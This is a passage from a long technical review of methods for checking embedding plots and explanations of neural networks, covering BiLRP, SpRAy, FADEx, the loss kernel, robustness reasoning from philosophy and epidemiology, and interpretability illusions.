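2. Do the same for B. The 3 consists of 1 from cloudiness and 2 from text, and the 4 comes entirely from text.
3. For each position in the vectors, multiply every share in A by every share in B. The first position gives 2 · 1, 2 · 2, 1 · 1 and 1 · 2. The second gives only 2 · 4, from the text in both images.
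4. Add up the products for each pair of features.

| | Cloudiness in B | Text in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudiness in A | 2 | 4 |
| Text in A | 1 | 10 |

The four entries add up to 17, of which text in both images contributes 10 and cloudiness in both only 2. A classifier based on these vectors would therefore respond mainly to text, even if both patients were ill.

In a deep network, LRP computes the shares in steps 1 and 2, once for each number in the vector. Eberle and colleagues prove that the shares still add up to the dot product if the network uses ReLU functions and has no constant terms. To save time, they used random projection to reduce the vectors of real images to 100 numbers each.

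BiLRP was tested on a problem with a known answer. A simple program compared two sequences of six digits and counted the matches, and a network learned to reproduce its results almost perfectly. The correct explanation was the list of matching digits, and BiLRP came closer to it than three simpler methods.

BiLRP also exposed a misleading similarity score. Eberle and colleagues tested whether an image network, VGG-16, recognises a scene when things in it move. They divided the average similarity of neighbouring video frames by the average similarity of all pairs of frames. The ratio rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31, which suggests that the deeper layers handle movement better. But in a clip of a footballer taking a corner kick, a sizeable part of the similarity came from the corner flag, which stayed still.

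### When the images change

If a group depends on an irrelevant feature, changing that feature should cause errors. Kauffmann and colleagues tested this on three general image models. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar vectors to different crops of the same image. The researchers trained classifiers on the models' vectors to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. For comparison, they included a network trained on labelled images.

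BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity between two garbage trucks to a text logo in the corner of both photographs. In photographs of people holding fish, all three models responded to the people and not to the fish. The researchers then added a similar logo to every truck image in the test. They also tested the fish classifiers on only the images with people, and reweighted the classes to weaken the link between people and particular kinds of fish. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

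| Model | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP after repair | 85.2 | 85.0 | | |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck results fit the explanation closely. Only CLIP lost much accuracy, and 55.1% of its errors were other vehicles misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models.

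The fish results are less clear. SimCLR's accuracy fell to 78.6% on images with people, but it was about the same (78.4%) on images without them. Barlow Twins was the only model that did much worse on images with people (75.6%) than on images without them (81.1%). The kinds of error are better evidence. Six of the classes often show people, and more than 70% of the errors by SimCLR and Barlow Twins put a fish into one of those six, compared with 55.4% for the network trained on labels.

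Kauffmann and colleagues think that these effects come more from the training methods than from the data. Text and faces help CLIP match a photograph with its caption. If a person is in the middle of a photograph of a fish, most crops include the person, so SimCLR and Barlow Twins can match the crops without representing the fish.

The researchers repaired CLIP's vectors rather than the classifier. From an early layer, they removed the five feature maps that responded most strongly to text. Feature maps are groups of neurons that each detect one pattern across the image. Adding the logo then made almost no difference to accuracy. Removing 20 maps reduced accuracy to 81.2% with or without the logo, so removing too many destroys useful information. The researchers reported no similar repair for PubMedCLIP.

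Distances between raw pixels can have the same weakness. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a detector that flags a photograph of a product as defective if it is far from all photographs of intact products. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, averaged 0.92 out of 1 across five kinds of product. Using a version of LRP, they traced part of the distances to fine detail such as wood grain. When they shrank the photographs with better software, which smooths out such detail, the score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring all the photographs, in training as well as in use, raised the score to 0.93.

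### Clustering the explanations

An earlier method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), works in the opposite order. It first explains a classifier's decision about each image, then clusters the explanations. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), which includes the case of a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The procedure has four steps:

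1. Use LRP to make a heatmap for every image, and shrink the heatmaps to a coarser grid.
2. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links for more similar ones. Let S be the table of link strengths, and D the diagonal table of each heatmap's total.
3. Find the eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹S with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each heatmap a short list of coordinates.
4. Cluster the heatmaps by these coordinates.

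Step 3 works because the table compares each heatmap's value with the average of its neighbours' values. Suppose two groups have no links between them. If every heatmap in one group has the value 1 and every heatmap in the other has 0, each value equals the average of its neighbours' values, so these values form an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. Heatmaps in the same group therefore get the same coordinates.

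In Delzer and Bender's example with handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red and all the other images were white. SpRAy divided the zeros into two clusters, one that the classifier recognised by colour and one that it recognised by shape. A person checking a few heatmaps might have seen only zeros recognised by shape.

Researchers often use t-SNE to display the result. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), Anders and colleagues applied t-SNE and UMAP to the coordinates from step 3. These plots can exaggerate the gap between two groups of explanations, just as they can between two groups of images, so the clusters still need checking against the heatmaps. SpRAy can also miss a shortcut. Delzer and Bender found that it performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the usual shortcut.

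### Explaining the position of a dot

Other methods explain the plot itself. Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, estimate how each feature affects the position of a dot. For each item, they take its nearest neighbours in the original space and fit a linear map from differences in features to differences in position, giving more weight to closer neighbours. Singular value decomposition then finds the direction v₁ in which a small change in the features moves the dot furthest, and a second direction v₂ at right angles to it. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the distances that the dot moves per unit of change, the importance of feature j is

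φ(j) = |v₁(j) · x(j)| + (λ₂/λ₁) · |v₂(j) · x(j)|,

where x(j) is the item's value for that feature.

Suppose raising feature 1 by one unit moves the dot two units to the right, raising feature 2 by one unit moves it one unit up, and feature 3 has no effect. For an item with values 1, 3 and 5, the importances are 1, 1.5 and 0. Adding 10 to feature 1 for every item would not change the distances between items, so the t-SNE or UMAP plot could stay the same, but the importance of feature 1 would rise from 1 to 11. The ranking therefore depends on where each feature's zero lies.

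FADEx also uses λ₁ as a distortion score, because λ₁ measures how much the plot stretches the item's neighbourhood. Its attribution also explains why items are grouped together. Meneses and colleagues ran t-SNE on VGG-16 vectors for 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs. Most images formed a cat group and a dog group, but some cats and dogs appeared together in small clusters. FADEx traced these clusters to wire fences and grids, which took up much of the photographs. If the vectors of these images are similar, the plot is accurate, so a distortion score can't reveal the problem.

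Meneses and colleagues tested FADEx's attributions by removing its 15 highest-ranked features, out of 64, from images of the digit zero. The group of zeros largely broke up in new UMAP and t-SNE plots. Removing 15 features chosen by another method, LXDR, had much less effect on the UMAP plot, so the number of features removed does not alone explain the result.

FADEx only approximates the plot near each dot. *From black box to glass box* (2025), by the biotechnology company Arcadia Science, describes a neural network that avoids this approximation. The network learns to place the dots using UMAP's own measure of error. It has no constant terms, so doubling all of an item's features doubles its coordinates. Each coordinate is exactly the sum of the item's features, each multiplied by a weight specific to that item. With weights of 2 and −1 and feature values of 3 and 1, for example, the coordinate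 is 6 − 1 = 5.

In a test on bone marrow cells, these sums matched the coordinates to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Many of the genes that differed most between cell types contributed little to the cells' positions, so the genes that distinguish a cluster are not always the ones that formed it. Arcadia Science's *Glass Box UMAP* (2026) turned the method into a software package and gives a simpler example with 178 wines, in which the amino acid proline helped group the wines of one variety.

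The contributions are exact only for the network's own plot, which can differ from an ordinary UMAP plot. Glass Box UMAP's *Comparison to UMAP* reports ten runs of each method on nine data sets. On eight of them, the most similar pair of plots looked very alike. On the ninth, a rolled-up sheet of points, the network did not reproduce UMAP's layout with its default settings. The package's makers advise users to compare its plots with standard ones.

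### Testing the explanations

Explanations can mislead too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. Second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests. Heatmaps based on plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation barely changed when the upper layers were random. The guided backpropagation heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which requires no training.

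An explanation that passes these tests depends on the network, but it can still assign relevance to the wrong features. BiLRP's results also depend on a setting, γ, that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Eberle and colleagues could choose the best γ for the digit sequences because they knew the right answer, but nobody knows the right answer for an X-ray. LRP also has to approximate the network's calculations as linear around a reference input, according to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025).

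The same uncertainty affects explanations of plots. In *MEDALLION*, Jung, He and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to copy an existing plot, then apply standard attribution methods to the copy. They warn that a copy can put every dot in the right place and still use different features from the original method. On a plot of immune cells, their method found known marker genes for B cells, which is useful outside evidence. But in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) note that earlier surveys agree that there is no common standard for evaluating explanations.

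Without a standard for comparison, the best test of an explanation is to change the feature it identifies, as researchers do when they intervene on a language model's activity. In the truck experiment, adding the logo caused the expected errors, and removing CLIP's response to text prevented most of them. Kauffmann and colleagues report no comparable test for the X-rays. The false alarms fit the BiLRP explanation, but the two sources may also differ in their equipment and patients. Covering the annotations and counting the false alarms again would help separate these causes.

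## Agreement between methods that share an assumption

Researchers often defend a plot by showing that a second method produces the same pattern. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used both UMAP and t-SNE to plot the activity of a language model that adds long numbers, and both plots showed a layered structure. They took this agreement as strong evidence that the structure exists in the original vectors. The agreement is weaker evidence if a single artefact could have produced both plots.

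### Layers and threads

In the sum 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5 and the columns to their right carry over 1, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 6. Wen and colleagues call a column's total before the carry, here 5, its raw sum. With three numbers, the carry is always 0, 1 or 2.

The language model Qwen3-4B solved 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. A UMAP plot showed the 2,560 numbers in its last layer just before it wrote the fifth digit of each answer. The plot had ten groups, one for each digit the model was about to write, and within each group the points separated by carry. Points whose raw sums (the column's digits added without the carry) ended in the same digit formed threads through neighbouring groups. For example, if the raw sum ends in 1, the thread runs through the groups for 1, 2 and 3 as the carry rises from 0 to 2. Wrong answers mostly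 lay in the sparse regions between groups.

The t-SNE plot showed the same groups and layers. PCA showed only the ten digit groups, and its first two components explained 18% of the variance. Wen and colleagues conclude that the structure is nonlinear. However, in their own probes, logistic regression, a linear method, identified the carry from the vectors with 96.8% accuracy and the last digit of the raw sum with 98.6%. Some directions in the vector space must therefore separate the layers, and the PCA plot may not show them because the differences between digits have more variance. Plotting more components would test this.

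The probes are good evidence for the layers because they don't depend on a plot. But they are closer to one result than two. When the model answers correctly, subtracting the carry from the output digit gives the last digit of the raw sum, so a vector that reveals the output digit and the carry also reveals the raw sum.

Wen and colleagues also claim that the threads are continuous, because the model estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down to get the carry. They call this quantity the carry potential:

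Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the raw sums of the columns to the right, starting with the nearest. In the example above, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. If the model's estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

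where δ is the fractional part of Φ and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With σ = 0.05, the chance is about 16% when Φ is 1.95 and almost zero when it is 1.5. The model's actual error rate followed this curve fairly well (R² = 0.80), and 93% of its errors at the fifth digit were off by exactly one.

The error curve uses only the problems and the answers, so distortion in a plot couldn't have caused it. However, it doesn't show that the model represents Φ. A model that used only the next one or two columns would also make most of its mistakes near whole numbers, because the carry depends on more distant columns only there.

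Two other tests used the vectors without a plot. Wen and colleagues measured the cosine distance from each vector to the average of a group in its thread. The distance increased as Φ moved away from that group's values in either direction, except in threads that would have to cross from 9 to 0. Three separate clusters in a row would give roughly the same result, so this result is stronger evidence for the order of the groups than for continuity between them.

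They also moved vectors along the line from the average for the answer 4 to the average for the answer 5. Two wrong answers near the boundary switched after small moves (0.1 and 0.3), while two correct answers far from it needed moves of about 0.5. The experiment shows that this direction affects the answer. But the model computes its answer from the last layer, so moving towards the average for 5 should favour 5 however the model represents carries, and answers near the boundary should switch first.

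### What t-SNE adds to UMAP

UMAP and t-SNE both start from each point's nearest neighbours but lay out the points differently. The t-SNE plot therefore makes it unlikely that the layers came from something specific to UMAP's layout, such as its minimum distance setting. It is much weaker evidence against errors in the neighbours or exaggerated gaps, because on impostor data t-SNE produces the same plot and UMAP keeps the same neighbours.

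Wen and colleagues also report trustworthiness scores of 0.995 for UMAP, 0.991 for t-SNE and 0.863 for PCA. These scores don't resolve the problem, because trustworthiness also compares neighbours.

Other plots in the same paper show how much the threads depend on the method. When the model added four numbers instead of three, the threads crossed in two dimensions but separated in a three-dimensional UMAP plot. Aligned UMAP, a version that keeps the plots of successive layers similar, broke the threads into pieces. Wen and colleagues attribute both the crossings and the breaks to the projection. If they are right, a connected thread in a plot needs the same scrutiny as a broken one.

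### Independence as a difference in errors

Two checks of a real pattern should agree, so independence can't mean that their results are unrelated. What matters is how they behave when the pattern is an artefact. Checks A and B are independent with respect to an artefact if an artefact that passes A is no more likely than any other to pass B:

P(A and B pass | artefact) = P(A passes | artefact) × P(B passes | artefact).

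The example below assumes that the same holds for real patterns.

Suppose that a pattern is as likely to be real as not, and that a check passes 90% of real patterns and 20% of artefacts. After one pass, the probability that the pattern is real is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45/0.55 = 0.82.

The value of a second pass depends on how the two checks are related:

| Second check | Probability that the pattern is real after both pass |
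|---|---|
| Equally accurate and independent | 0.405 / (0.405 + 0.02) = 0.95 |
| Equally accurate, but passes 60% of the artefacts that passed the first | 0.405 / (0.405 + 0.06) = 0.87 |
| Always gives the same result as the first | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82 |
| Less accurate (passes 70% of real patterns and 30% of artefacts), but independent | 0.315 / (0.315 + 0.03) = 0.91 |

The less accurate check in the last row adds more than the partly dependent one in the second row, so a crude test with different weaknesses can be more useful than another sophisticated plot.

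Nobody knows these percentages for UMAP and t-SNE in general, but researchers can estimate some of them by running both methods on many data sets from a null model and counting how often the second shows the pattern when the first does. If 200 of 1,000 data sets show the pattern under the first method and 40 of those 200 also show it under the second, the two checks look independent for this kind of artefact, but if all 200 show it under both, the second check adds nothing.

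In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher William Wimsatt (1981) makes a similar argument for relying on several methods. He calls a result robust if it stays the same across independent ways of obtaining it. If m ways fail independently, each with probability p, they all fail together with probability pᵐ. Three such methods that each fail 20% of the time would all fail only 0.8% of the time. By contrast, a chain of reasoning becomes less reliable as steps are added, because every step must succeed. Ten steps that are each 95% reliable all succeed only about 60% of the time.

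The main difficulty is establishing that the methods fail independently, and Wimsatt gives an example in which biologists got this wrong. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models implied that group selection, in which evolution favours some groups of organisms over others, rarely matters. Michael Wade then found in experiments with flour beetles that group selection could overwhelm selection between individuals. When he examined the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that each biased the results against group selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions and five models made all five, so their agreement was what Wimsatt calls illusory robustness.

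Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that one well-known defence of robustness requires a kind of probabilistic independence that models cannot have, and that a weaker version of the defence also fails in most cases, if not all. This is a serious objection to multiplying probabilities as in the table, but less of a problem for the more modest claim that a new check removes a particular source of error.

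### Agreement caused by the method

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) point out that a test score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. They therefore ask for evidence that different methods of measuring the same trait agree (convergent validity) and that measures of different traits do not agree too closely, even if they use the same method (discriminant validity).

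One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Ratings of courtesy and honesty by other children correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The courtesy ratings therefore had much more in common with the honesty ratings than with another measure of courtesy.

Agreement between UMAP and t-SNE plots is convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence would show that the two methods don't produce similar layers from data with a different structure. If they also produced continuous threads through clusters with no data between them, their agreement on the threads would be only weak evidence that the threads are real.

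Campbell and Fiske acknowledge that independence is a matter of degree, and that what counts as trait or method depends on the researcher's purpose. For example, a tendency to agree with every statement can distort the results of one test, while another test is designed to measure it. Wimsatt later wondered whether the phenomenon was especially hard to separate from the tools of analysis in this research, and Fiske agreed. The same ambiguity affects plots of neural networks when the claim is about neighbourhoods, because a method based on neighbours then measures the property in question. Such a plot can be good evidence about which vectors are neighbours even though it is poor evidence about the gaps between them.

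### Ruling out a particular rival

Schupbach (2018) argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that the usual definitions of independence don't match how scientists use multiple tests. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw it in the pollen of one plant. He then saw it in other kinds of pollen, which ruled out the unusual shape of the first pollen as the cause. Later he saw it in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force in living matter as the explanation.

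These experiments were similar in most respects and shared many possible sources of error, such as the water and the method of suspending the particles, so they were far from independent by the standard definitions. Each was still useful because it differed from the previous one in the respect that mattered. On Schupbach's account, a new test strengthens a hypothesis if we would expect the result under that hypothesis and its absence under a remaining rival.

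By this account, the t-SNE plot in the addition study is useful but limited evidence that the layers are real. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the layers are real, a 30% chance that UMAP's layout created them and a 20% chance that they have another cause, such as errors in the neighbours. Suppose also that t-SNE would show the layers in every case except the one where UMAP's layout created them. Seeing them with t-SNE then raises the probability that they are real from 50% to 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. A third method that used the same neighbours would not change this probability.

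The continuity of the threads would need a different test. One could replace the vectors for each combination of digit and carry with random points scattered evenly around the same average, so that the points within a group have no connection to Φ, and then run UMAP again. If the threads still looked continuous, the original threads would not be evidence for a continuous carry. If they broke up, it would be much less likely that the original continuity was an artefact of UMAP.

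Reasoning by elimination covers only the rival explanations someone has thought of. Schupbach's formula groups all other explanations into a "catch-all", and a test can leave the catch-all's probability unchanged or even raise it. In the example above, the probability of another cause rises from 20% to 29% after the t-SNE plot. His calculation also assumes that the test would almost certainly fail if the rival explanation were true, whereas many artefacts would make failure only somewhat more likely.

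### Triangulation in epidemiology

Epidemiologists call their version of this approach triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it as combining results from approaches whose main sources of bias are different and unrelated. The approaches must address the same question, and researchers should state the likely biases of each and, where possible, their direction.

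Under this definition, applying several statistical methods to one data set is not triangulation if all of them share the same measurement errors and missing variables. Similar results would then probably be wrong in the same way. The comparison between UMAP and t-SNE has this weakness because both use the same vectors.

Approaches that look different can also share a bias. Lawlor and colleagues discuss two ways to estimate the effect of LDL cholesterol on heart disease. One uses randomised trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, and the other uses natural variants of the gene for the protein that statins target. If statins also affect the heart by another route, the gene variants probably do too, so both estimates would be wrong for the same reason. Variants of unrelated genes would be a better comparison.

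Triangulation works best when the methods have opposite biases. t-SNE and PCA come close to this for gaps between groups, because t-SNE can exaggerate a gap, whereas PCA can only shrink one. A gap in a PCA plot must therefore exist in the original vectors, although it may be small compared with the spread that the plot leaves out. In the addition study, PCA supports the grouping by digit but not the layers within each group.

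Epidemiologists also use negative controls, which are comparisons where the suspected cause should have no effect but the biases should remain. *Evidence triangulation in health research* (Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith, 2025) gives the example of mothers' smoking during pregnancy and obesity in their children. The father's smoking should have little effect in the womb, but it is linked to much the same family circumstances as the mother's. If the father's smoking also predicts obesity, those circumstances may explain part of the association with the mother's smoking. A null model serves the same purpose for a plot.

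*Triangulation in biomedical research* (Wolters, 2025) supports the approach but describes several ways it can go wrong. Methods may agree because a bias in the data affects them all. Researchers may report only the results that agree, which is a particular risk with t-SNE and UMAP because their settings are easy to change. Involving other researchers reduces this risk.

Wolters also warns that disagreement between populations may reflect either bias or a real difference. Wen and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity when they plotted two small networks that other researchers had trained only to do arithmetic. The partly trained network's plot showed connected threads, while the fully trained network's plot showed more isolated groups. Wen and colleagues suggest that training sharpens the groups, but judging from the plots alone, the difference could also come from how UMAP drew them.

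### What two checks could miss together

According to *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions*, approaches can differ in their methods, in the population they sample and in how they measure the variables. For a neural network, the corresponding choices are the analysis, the inputs and the activity that researchers record. The analysis involves two further choices, a measure of distance and often a graph of neighbours. The table lists what a pair of checks could miss if they share one of these:

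| Shared element | Example of a pair | Artefact that both could miss | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour graph | UMAP plot and clusters found in the same graph | Groups that come from accidental links in a small, noisy sample | New samples, or a linear probe tested on new items |
| Distance | UMAP plot and distances to group averages, both with cosine distance | A pattern that depends on ignoring the vectors' lengths or on the choice of origin | The same analysis with centred vectors and ordinary distance |
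| Network activity | PCA plot and linear probe at the same layer | A pattern that exists only at that layer, or that the network doesn't use | Other layers, interventions and the model's answers |
| Data | Plot of the activity and error rates on the same problems | A pattern that comes from how researchers chose or worded the problems | New problems chosen in a different way |

Two checks that share a neighbour graph normally also share the distance, the activity and the data, so the artefacts in every row can affect both. Checks that share only the data are exposed to far fewer artefacts. The models' answers in David and Fomin's comparison of four measures are an example.

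The evidence for the addition study can also be sorted by the assumptions its methods share. The two plots and the trustworthiness scores all depend on neighbours, as do two of the three methods that Wen and colleagues used to estimate how many dimensions each thread occupies. The distances to group averages don't use the neighbour graph, and the linear probes use neither the graph nor a choice of distance, but both still use the same activity. The error curve is the only evidence that doesn't use the activity.

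Wen and colleagues also found the threads in UMAP plots of two other models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT, and similar error curves for both. The results are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model's training, but the threads could still be an artefact that UMAP produces for any model that sorts its vectors by digit and carry.

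## One workflow from similarity to explanation

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) combined a new similarity measure with UMAP to map how an image network groups 10,000 photographs. The map separates animals from objects and has regions for dogs, birds and cars. They tested the similarities in several ways but did much less to test the map itself.

### Similarity from shared errors

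The loss kernel compares two inputs by how a network's errors on them change when its weights change. The loss ℓ(z; w) measures the error that a network with weights w makes on input z. Adam and colleagues start from a trained network with weights w* and make thousands of slightly altered copies, whose weights they draw at random from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−γ‖w − w*‖² / 2),

where L(w) is the loss on the training data. The first factor favours copies that still perform well, and the second keeps them close to the original. The loss kernel is the covariance of two inputs' losses across the copies:

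K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)].

Dividing it by √(K(z, z) · K(z′, z′)) gives the correlation R(z, z′).

For example, suppose four copies have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 2 on a photograph of a terrier, 2, 4, 6 and 4 on a spaniel, and 2, 3, 2 and 1 on a lorry. The losses for the two dogs rise and fall in proportion, so R is 1. For the terrier and the lorry, R is 0. UMAP receives the distances 1 − R, which are 0 between the two dogs and 1 between the terrier and the lorry.

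Most maps of neural networks compare the activity that different inputs produce. The loss kernel doesn't use this activity directly, so it could help to check such maps. Adam and colleagues consider it an open question how the two kinds of similarity are related.

### A test on arithmetic

If a network solves two tasks with separate sets of weights, the covariance between their inputs should be zero. The total loss is then the sum of a separate part for each task. The exponential turns this sum into a product, so the two sets of weights, and the losses that depend on them, vary independently across the copies.

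Adam and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that had learned to add and divide modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. Across 10,000 problems, the covariances between tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. The UMAP plot had a cluster for each task and a small third one for divisions of 0, whose answer is always 0. A single principal component, calculated from the losses, also separated the tasks well, and would put a random addition and a random division in the right order about 93% of the time.

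The right answer is only partly known, because nobody has established that this network uses separate mechanisms. The two tasks also used different symbols for the numbers, and a transformer has separate weights for each symbol, so the symbols alone could produce some of the separation. Training a network only on addition, with half the problems in each set of symbols, would show how much of the separation comes from the symbols.

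### The map of photographs

For the real network, Adam and colleagues used Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They compared its similarities with WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. For each photograph, they took the 30 most correlated photographs with other labels and counted how many shared a WordNet category with it. These neighbours shared categories more often than chance would predict. This result comes from the correlations, so UMAP can't have caused it.

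An untrained network served as a null model and exposed an artefact. After ten steps of random changes to its weights, the correlations perfectly revealed the photographs' labels, although the network had learned nothing. This happened because changes to the last layer raised or lowered the loss for all photographs with the same label together. Adam and colleagues therefore removed the links between photographs with the same label before running UMAP. The untrained network's map then showed almost no structure. The broad division between animals and objects began to appear by training step 710, so that division depends on what the network learned.

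They also varied γ, which controls how close the copies stay to the original. A photograph's neighbours tended to match it in colour at low values and in category at high values. A claim about how the network groups photographs therefore needs to specify γ.

In another test, the researchers gave 1,000 training photographs random wrong labels. The losses of these photographs varied more across the copies, with an average variance of 2.14 compared with 1.11 for the others. This is good evidence that the method detects memorised examples, because they knew which labels were wrong without using a plot, but it is not evidence about the groups in the map.

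For the main ImageNet map, Adam and colleagues report a single UMAP projection, with no other seeds, settings or projection methods. The WordNet comparison supports the claim that related photographs are neighbours, but not the positions of the regions or the gaps between them. Related animals also look alike, so a comparison with a simpler similarity measure, such as one based on pixels, would show how much the loss kernel adds. Adam and colleagues did not intervene on the network, and they acknowledge that their method reveals correlation, not causation.

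### Seven steps

The following sequence would fill most of these gaps:

1. State the claim. "Dogs form a group", "the group is far from the others" and "the network uses the group to classify dogs" need different evidence. Choosing the claim first also makes it harder to adjust it to the results.
2. Measure it in the original space, with a score that fits the claim and a known chance level. For the loss kernel, this means using the table of correlations and not the UMAP coordinates.
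3. Repeat the projection with other settings and seeds and with a linear method. This shows which parts of the picture depend on one choice of method.
4. Run a null model through the whole analysis. New plots of the same similarities would all have contained the label artefact, but the untrained network revealed it.
5. Inspect individual items and their attributions. A group may be real but depend on an irrelevant feature, as the X-rays with similar annotations did.
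6. Intervene if the claim is about what the network uses. A network can represent something that has no effect on its answers.
7. Test the explanation on new inputs, because all the earlier steps may have used the same data.

The first step determines how much of the rest is necessary. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of claim. A probe can support a claim about association, such as that the weekday can be read from a model's activity. The claim that changing the activity changes the answers needs an intervention. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as what the model would have answered to this question if its activity had been different, and also needs assumptions about what would have stayed the same.

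Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. Readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. This share depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use only to mean that the information is present.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors who make causal claims to list their assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. When researchers move a model's activity from Monday to Thursday, for instance, they assume the change doesn't activate a normally inactive pathway. None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined in detail had a section on such assumptions. Eight relied at least partly on a performance measure instead. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so these figures don't show how common the problem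 is.

### Simplified models on new inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of why the last step is needed. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. It does this by comparing a vector for the current position with vectors for earlier positions. The researchers used singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to project these vectors onto a few directions, then ran the model with the simplified vectors.

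With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions often differed. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model failed on some sequences with 11 or 12 levels that the original handled correctly. The main directions captured coarse features, such as whether the number of levels was odd or even, but missed details needed for harder sequences.

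Another simplification made the model attend only to the position with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original except on more deeply nested sequences, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplified model can therefore make the original look worse or better than it is.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in larger models trained to complete Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. When the researchers simplified one component that helps a model repeat earlier words, agreement on those words fell to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, so new inputs are a strong test only if they differ in a way that matters to the explanation.

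The models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. But the experiments show that a projection can preserve nearly all of a model's behaviour on one data set and still omit what the model needs on another.

### How analysts choose a projection

Analysts often skip even the early steps. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis that used dimensionality reduction. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Forty-four per cent of the papers gave no specific reason for their choice of method. In many, analysts used t-SNE or UMAP to judge distances between clusters or cluster density, although PCA and multidimensional scaling suit those tasks better. The pattern was similar in papers published after well-known guides had warned against this.

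The review may underestimate the problem. Jeon and colleagues count finding outliers as a suitable use of t-SNE and UMAP, based on a study of how well people performed such tasks, but Bergam and colleagues found that both methods can hide extreme outliers among the other points.

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated clusters. Four of the 12 said they did so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they feared reviewers would criticise a less familiar method. Twelve people are too few to estimate how common these habits are, but the interviews help explain why published plots may look more clustered than the data.

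In a second set of interviews, eight experts on dimensionality reduction agreed that misuse persists. Five said software was partly to blame, because t-SNE and UMAP have polished, well-maintained packages and many alternatives do not.

Jeon and colleagues reluctantly propose automating the choice with a hypothetical program, VoyagerDR, which would select the method and settings given the analyst's data and task. They worry that users would rely on it without learning how the methods work. The program would discourage people from adjusting settings until clusters appear, and would require them to name a task first. But a program that maximises a quality score could still choose a misleading plot, as the fakes made by Machado and colleagues show. If it returned only one plot, it would also hide how much the picture depends on the settings. Returning several plots and a null model would be safer.

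### When explanations disagree

Detailed explanations can depend on an analyst's choices as much as plots do. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". To explain the answer "Mary", researchers look for a circuit, a small set of the network's connections that produces that answer. Mahale asked whether two competent auditors would find the same circuit.

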